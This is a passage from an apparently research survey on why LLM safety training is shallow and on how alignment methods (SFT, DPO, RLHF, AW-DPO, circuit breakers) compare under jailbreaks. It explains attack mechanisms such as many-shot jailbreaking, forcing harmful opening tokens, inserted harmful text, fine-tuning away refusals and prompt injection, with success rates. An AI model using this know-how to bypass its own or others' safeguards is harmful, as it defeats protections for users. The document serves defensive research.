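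Repeating the experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B gave an estimated β about five times smaller than in the chat model. This hints that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out (higher β). If training cut α from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed for even odds of bad behaviour would fall from about five to three. In practice, the chat model held out better at first, still giving only good answers after one sentence, while the base model was already giving some bad ones.

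Wolf and colleagues present the effect of RLHF on β as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weak. The chat model's prompts contained the markers that separate turns in a conversation, while the base model's had plain line breaks. The format clearly mattered, because the chat model kept behaving well when its prompts had plain line breaks, and the researchers used it in that format as their stand-in for the well-behaved component. The same kind of statements had a strong effect in one format and little in the other, which a count of sentences can't explain.

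### Is the mixture a good description?

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so the theory assumes nothing by describing a model this way. It does assume that the ill-behaved component stays bad after every possible prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues used a simple classifier to separate good from bad statements based on Llama's internal signals, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that its outputs follow a mixture of this kind.

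Later experiments tested the formula more directly, using prompts that contain many examples of bad behaviour, an attack known as many-shot jailbreaking. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the character of, for instance, a psychopath. They fitted the log-odds of an answer in character with

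b + am + cNᵏ,

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of any activation steering, and a, b, c and k are constants. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, on data left out of the fitting, was 0.98. But k was below 1, so each example added less evidence than the one before.

Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they show that the attack still works if β shrinks slowly enough, though the prompt can need to be much longer. If evidence grew with the square root of the prompt's length, the example above would need about 190 sentences instead of 14, and cutting α to one in a trillion would quadruple the length instead of doubling it. Making bad behaviour rarer would then protect the model more than the simple version suggests.

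Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back. In toy models trained on artificial data, small amounts of SFT also mainly changed the starting probability of each task, while DPO changed more of what the models knew about each task. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. Across seven post-trained models, an S-shaped curve not based on Bayes' rule fitted slightly better than their Bayesian law.

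*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a fixed β. On four datasets, fine-tuning greatly reduced how much each added example raised the likelihood of bad behaviour, often to zero. Cleaning up the input before it reached the model also helped. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which assumes that β is above zero, but the fine-tuning result shows that training can do more than lower α.

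### Can a developer detect the prompt or remove the component?

A prompt built as the theorem describes should be easy to notice. It works because a well-behaved writer would almost never produce it, and a filter could check for such text. A person would also notice a dozen sentences of open hostility. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a service that screens its inputs, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help.

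In the unfinished paper *Jailbreak Paradox*, Rao (2024) argues that no classifier can detect every jailbreak perfectly, and that a weaker model can't tell whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. But an imperfect filter can still make attacks slower and more expensive. A more practical problem is that many successful attacks look nothing like text from an ill-behaved writer. Some are strings of apparent nonsense, and others are polite conversations that gradually become harmful.

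Getting α to zero is harder. A language model gives every token some probability, so no harmful answer is impossible unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Making α tiny doesn't help much. Keeping the odds below even for 1,000 sentences with a β of 1 would require an α smaller than about 10⁻⁴³⁴. If β really is constant, a developer who expects long attacks has to change the components.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without the mixture. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, which is the way of asking about it. The attacker can change only the query. They also consider long pieces of text, rather than single sentences as Wolf and colleagues do. Under their assumptions, some queries will always get harmful answers from an aligned model. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that alignment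 does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining. They support that assumption by citing experiments that got harmful answers from aligned models just by changing how the software samples tokens.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the same assumption with research on reasoning, in which reinforcement learning changed how often models used their existing abilities but added no new ones. If safety training works the same way, it makes refusals more likely but doesn't remove the ability to give harmful answers. Su and colleagues' own results suggest that training can still improve safety, even if imperfectly. A small change to the RLHF objective, designed to make safe answers more likely, beat ordinary RLHF on both AdvBench and HarmBench.

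### The first few tokens

The second explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃ … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Training can make the whole product tiny by reducing only the first factor. An attacker who gets the first token in place then faces a model that is no safer than before.

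A model that starts an answer with a refusal tends to keep refusing, so teaching it how to start one is nearly enough to make it look safe. Qi and colleagues found several signs of this in Llama 2 7B. On 330 harmful requests, the chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

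In harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat model's token probabilities and the base model's was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Forcing the first five tokens of a harmful answer made the chat model continue harmfully 42.1% of the time, and forcing 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse in the middle. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained, and once those nearly always begin with a refusal, harmful openings hardly ever appear in training.

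*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, SFT raises that token's internal score in proportion to 1 − p. A base model that has already read "I cannot" can easily predict the rest of a refusal, so the later tokens have little effect on training. The proof assumes that p gets close to 1, but in two Llama base models it levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect on real models is probably weaker than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on.

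The two explanations fit together. Suppose the ill-behaved component starts an answer with "Sure" half the time, and the well-behaved one does so once in a million. Forcing the answer to start with that word adds ln(500,000), or about 13, to the log-odds of the ill-behaved component, almost as much as 14 sentences would add with a β of 1. Both the base model and the chat model would then continue as the ill-behaved component, which would explain why their probabilities differ so little later in a harmful answer.

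### Making refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal. On Llama 2 7B chat, this cut the success rate of forced openings to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that only change the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the 330 requests. GCG's fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, so the remedy helped least against the one attack that works through the prompt. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

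Lyu and colleagues tested whether this protection extends to the rest of the answer. They let a model begin a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point and had the model continue. They compared ordinary refusal training, Qi and colleagues' remedy and their own method. Their method inserts harmful text where the model seems most likely to continue it, then trains the model to refuse. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2 7B chat with 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

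| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Inserted later, 25 tokens | Inserted later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after inserted text | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings also helped a lot against inserted text, but not as much. Lyu and colleagues always trained with 50 tokens of harmful text, while the original remedy used varying lengths, so the original might have worked a little better.

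An attacker needs control over the model's output to force an opening or insert text. Anyone running an open model has that control, but most users of a commercial chatbot can only write prompts. Against attacks that use only prompts, which are more relevant to these users, Lyu and colleagues' training cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%. Lyu and colleagues did not run these attacks on a model trained with Qi and colleagues' remedy, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from inserting text later in the answer.

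Other recent methods also change later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with DPO in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO. The effect was nearly as large between positions 20 and 100, and the models resisted forced openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large difference from the base model throughout answers to safety-related prompts and a small one on general prompts. A large difference shows that training changed the later tokens, but testing whether they became safer still requires an attack.

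In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request and commits to a decision before replying. Training changed the whole assessment, not just the opening words. But overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the decision is still an obvious target for an attacker who controls the output.

The model may also have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal signals at those tokens showed that the text was harmful, and they became clearer as the answer grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. This suggests that some models continue harmful answers because they don't use the information they have.

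The shallowness of refusals may also explain why fine-tuning removes them so easily. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Limiting how far the predictions for the first five tokens could change kept the rate at 4.6% after the full fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% without the limit. The limit had little effect on performance in harmless tasks such as summarising conversations. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also protects a small set of tokens during fine-tuning, but selects those on which the base and safety-trained models differ most. Both defences require the developer to control the fine-tuning, so neither protects a model that anyone can download.

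Most of this evidence comes from a few small open models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that tracing refusals to a particular part of a model does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

### What this predicts for different methods

RLHF, refusal training and system prompts mostly suppress bad behaviour. In the mixture theory, they lower α or add evidence for the well-behaved component, so they should work well against short, plain requests and fail against long prompts in the style of the badly behaved component. The early-token account predicts that they will also fail when something gets the model past the opening words of its answer. Activation steering also suppresses behaviour, at least for the behaviours that Bigelow and colleagues tested. It shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount, which more examples in the prompt could cancel out.

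After knowledge is removed, the ill-behaved component still complies with requests but cannot answer them correctly. A longer prompt or a forced opening cannot fix that unless it supplies the missing fact, as in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Under both accounts, removing knowledge should help much less against abuse or other behaviour that needs no special knowledge.

Methods that change the components should instead lower β, because when a model has learned to turn back from harmful text, that text is weaker evidence that more harm will follow. Researchers can test this by measuring how quickly bad behaviour becomes more likely as a prompt gets longer. Suppression lowers the initial probability but does not change the rate of increase, which is roughly what Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. The fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* did reduce the rate. Circuit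 breakers should also reduce it by making harmful text impossible to continue, but their poor results in multi-turn conversations suggest that they only partly succeed.

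## Direct comparisons of methods and tests by adaptive attackers

Most of the studies so far compared a new method with one or two older ones, each with its own models, data and attacks. A better way to rank methods is to train the same model in several ways and give every version the same harmful requests. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open base models.

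### Six ways of training four models

Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model in four ways. Ordinary SFT used 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, and safety SFT used 16,000 of these plus 4,000 harmful requests with refusals. The other two used the same two datasets, but before each answer GPT-4o added an explanation of why the request was harmful or safe and how the answer followed. They then applied DPO to the safety SFT model, and their own method, alignment-weighted DPO (AW-DPO), to the model trained on the safety data with reasoning.

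The test requests came from SORRY-Bench and covered 44 categories of harm. The models received each request in its plain form and in 20 altered forms, which used persuasion techniques, writing styles such as slang, encodings such as the Caesar cipher, or other languages such as Tamil. GPT-4o judged the answers. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate, averaged over all 21 forms. The second is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

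| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.3%, 17.8% | 40.7%, 29.1% | 39.0%, 38.7% | 41.4%, 42.2% |
| SFT | 39.7%, 45.3% | 32.0%, 51.6% | 33.6%, 58.6% | 41.0%, 50.7% |
| Safety SFT | 26.0%, 43.8% | 11.3%, 52.0% | 9.2%, 60.5% | 30.2%, 48.3% |
| SFT with reasoning | 28.5%, 44.4% | 24.0%, 50.6% | 16.4%, 58.7% | 25.2%, 55.0% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 7.6%, 44.1% | 7.6%, 51.6% | 5.4%, 58.9% | 6.6%, 55.4% |
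| Safety SFT, then DPO | 9.1%, 41.5% | 1.0%, 50.6% | 1.0%, 58.0% | 3.8%, 41.5% |
| AW-DPO | 3.4%, 45.2% | 0.6%, 48.5% | 0.8%, 58.3% | 0.9%, 54.7% |

On all four models, safety examples helped, adding reasoning to them helped more, and AW-DPO had the lowest average rate. Other rankings depended on the model. DPO without reasoning beat safety SFT with reasoning on every model except Llama 2, and reasoning without safety examples beat safety examples without reasoning only on Mistral.

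The results also depended on the type of attack. On Llama 2, requests in other languages succeeded 26.4% of the time after DPO and 4.1% after AW-DPO, but plain requests succeeded slightly less often after DPO (6.6%) than after AW-DPO (8.4%).

The averages also include some very weak attacks. Against the Llama 2 base model, plain requests succeeded 78.2% of the time and encoded ones only 0.7%, presumably because the model couldn't decode them. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

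Hu and colleagues' main example of DPO harming general ability is Mistral, whose MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 41.5%. However, the paper reports exactly the same average and standard deviation for Llama 2 after DPO, so the Mistral figure may be a copying error. DPO lowered the other three models' scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

### What alignment weighting adds

A model trained to reason before answering can go wrong in either part of its output. In about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, the reasoning was sound but the final answer was unsafe, or the reverse. Ordinary DPO treats the output as a single piece. AW-DPO calculates a separate DPO loss for each part and adds them:

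w₁ L(reasoning) + w₂ L(final answer), with w₁ = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂) and w₂ = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂).

Here d₁ is how much more harmful GPT-4o rates the reasoning in the worse output than in the better one, and d₂ is the same difference for the final answers. If d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so training concentrates on the final answer. The researchers build the pairs by having the model write five outputs for each disguised harmful request from WildJailbreak, then matching safe outputs with harmful ones.

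The two DPO rows in the table differ in their starting point, preference data and loss, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights. Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Llama 3.1 by running ordinary DPO on the same data as AW-DPO. The attack success rate was 1.8% with ordinary DPO and 0.8% with AW-DPO. Most of the gap came from encoded requests; the two methods did equally well on plain ones. DPO without reasoning had an attack success rate of 1.0% on this model, so reasoning added little once preference training was complete.

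The results are also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Hu and colleagues used twice the learning rate on Llama 3.2 that they used on the other models. At the lower learning rate, AW-DPO's attack success rate was 1.9%, worse than ordinary DPO's 1.0%. Across the five learning rates they tried, AW-DPO's attack success rate ranged from 0.6% to 7.6%, a wider range than the gap between many of the methods in the table.

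GPT-4o scored both the outputs used for training and the final test, so the models may partly have learned what GPT-4o marks down. Its scores for reasoning were also unstable, which makes the weights noisy. When the researchers reworded its instructions, the correlation between old and new scores was 0.91 for final answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals are weak because they do not depend on reasoning. To test this, they switched off some attention heads, components that carry information between words, in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 51.3% to 32.8%, while its rate of safe answers to harmful requests barely changed. This is suggestive, but the harmful requests were plain ones that a model may recognise without much reasoning. The disabled heads were also in early layers, where the researchers'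 classifiers could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much those heads contribute to reasoning.

### The starting model changes the ranking

Hu and colleagues also compared AW-DPO with other published methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those methods started from the base model and others from Meta's chat version, which had already been through post-training. STAIR, the strongest of these other methods, searches through possible reasoning steps and trains the model on the results.

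| Method | Starting model | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Base | 25.8% | 44.9% |
| AW-DPO | Base | 0.8% | 58.3% |
| None added | Chat | 7.2% | 63.3% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | Chat | 6.1% | 59.4% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | Chat | 4.6% | 61.8% |
| STAIR | Chat | 3.1% | 70.4% |
| AW-DPO | Chat | 2.9% | 65.3% |
| STAIR, three rounds of DPO | Chat | 1.3% | 71.3% |

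AW-DPO looks best when results from different starting models are compared together. Among methods that started from the chat model, STAIR with three rounds of DPO was both safer and more accurate, though Hu and colleagues point out that it takes much more computation.

The effect of safety SFT with reasoning depended heavily on the starting model. It cut the base model's attack success rate from 39.0% to 5.4%, but the chat model's only from 7.2% to 6.1%. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on the chat model from 3.4% to 6.1%. Representation rerouting had a similar weakness. It cut the success rate of requests in other languages from 21.4% to 7.5%, but plain requests succeeded 5.5% of the time.

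### Comparisons that include RLHF

For an RLHF comparison, Hu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 7B chat, which came from the same base model as their AW-DPO model, rather than training their own. Its average attack success rate was 5.5%, compared with 3.4% for AW-DPO, and the two models' MMLU scores were almost equal. The comparison is loose because Meta used different data and several kinds of training.

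Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took copies of a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained them on the same mix of general and safety data using RLHF, DPO and two related methods. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair of answers. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They also tried best-of-16 selection, using the reward model from the RLHF run to choose among the starting model's answers.

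The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer to a harmful question. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the other two sets of questions test how well the training generalised.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
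| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| RLHF | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO and RLHF were clearly the safest. DPO did better than RLHF on two sets and about equally well on the third, which is good evidence that supervised training on preferences can match reinforcement learning on ordinary harmful questions. KTO was slightly safer than RLHF on test questions from the training source but far less safe on DataAdvisor, so testing only on questions from the training source would not have shown this weakness.

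Best-of-16 selection did much worse here than in the 2022 red-teaming study, where it was the hardest type of model to attack. The main reason is probably the model that wrote the samples. If 91.3% of its answers are harmful, all 16 independent samples would be harmful 23% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would then return a harmful answer. The actual rate of harmful answers was 73.9%, so either some questions drew them almost every time or the reward model often preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

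Neither the SFT nor the best-of-16 results came from a model trained on safety demonstrations, so the poor results don't show that SFT is a bad way to teach safety. More importantly, the questions were not jailbreaks. Janiak and colleagues' comparison is a better-controlled test of RLHF than Hu and colleagues', but its prompts are less adversarial.

### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers have broken most of the defences they were tried against, including many that had stopped nearly all attacks in static tests. A method's rank in the tables above could therefore change once attackers search for prompts that work against the specific model.

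Hu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A persuasion attack succeeded 25% of the time before AW-DPO training and 1.25% afterwards. GPTFuzz, which repeatedly alters jailbreak templates to find ones that work, succeeded 5% of the time both before and after, although that rate had little room to fall.

DPO was similarly uneven in Zhao and colleagues' chat models, protecting them against PAIR but not reliably against GCG. In Lu, Liu and colleagues' tests of multi-turn attacks, the choice of training data seems to have mattered more than whether the method was SFT, DPO or circuit breakers.

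### How current frontier models stand

Leading models are now much harder to jailbreak than those of a year or two ago, but attacks still succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model without the separate safeguards used in deployment. In the hardest tests, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so the improvement is evidence that the model's resistance extends to new attacks.

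OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because OpenAI builds its static jailbreak tests from prompts designed to beat earlier models.

Prompt injection has also become harder but is still possible. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, tried 1,810 selected attacks on models working as agents. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

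A newer model can be less robust than its predecessor during development. SecureBio, an independent organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas a comparable variant of GPT-6 Astra had refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

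The independent study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that their remaining weaknesses are more extensive than aggregate figures suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the newer Fable 5.1. This finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it applies to a model protected by classifiers.

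### Why no single method gets the credit

OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model on examples of how written principles apply to real situations, and against an automated attacker that tries to inject malicious instructions. Astra's results reflect all of these methods together. Only OpenAI could separate their effects, by training copies of the model that each leave out one method, and that would be expensive.

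Safeguards outside the model make alignment methods even harder to compare. Anthropic describes its classifiers for Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. A blocked request may therefore reveal nothing about how the model itself would have answered.

In SecureBio's test, every variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with full production safeguards refused every screening-evasion request, while the early variant without classifiers rarely refused them. Someone who tested only the finished product might have credited the refusals to the model's alignment training.

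### Obstacles to comparing results across studies

Studies use different judges: Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Janiak and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, and *SafeEvo* (2026), another comparison of SFT and DPO, used the classifier Llama Guard 3. Results from a single developer can also be hard to interpret. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that grading errors explained some of the decline and a real regression seemed to explain the rest. OpenAI had also removed the StrongREJECT prompts that all its models, including older ones, handled safely, so its scores can't be compared with results on the full set.

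People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Attack success rates also count trivial and dangerous lapses equally. Anthropic says there is no common standard for severity and has proposed a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale considers how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is, among other things.

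Results are also hard to compare when tests allow different numbers of attempts, and a formula can't always correct for the difference. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and its predecessor resisted 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 15 of them would succeed at least once about 3% of the time against Astra and 44% of the time against the predecessor. Gray Swan's estimates of 8.5% and 27.0% are closer together, presumably because its attacks were different and some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

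Starting models and training data also vary. *SafeEvo* started from an instruction-tuned Mistral model because the base version did not reliably follow the required format. It also trained its SFT and DPO models on different safety datasets, so any difference between the models could come from the data. Many of the other experiments started from chat models already trained with RLHF, so they show what a method adds to RLHF but not whether it could replace RLHF.

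A method can also score well by making a model refuse too much. Hu and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, and MMLU would not reveal over-refusal. All of AW-DPO's preference pairs came from harmful prompts, so training did little to teach the model to keep answering harmless ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO models had low attack success rates, but they also refused too many harmless requests.

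Janiak and colleagues measured false refusals, and none of their trained models refused more than about 5% of ordinary instructions. They kept the rate low partly by limiting how far RLHF could move the model from its starting point, after finding that false refusals rose steeply when it moved further. With a looser limit, the same method and data might have produced a model that looked safer if only harmful answers were reported.
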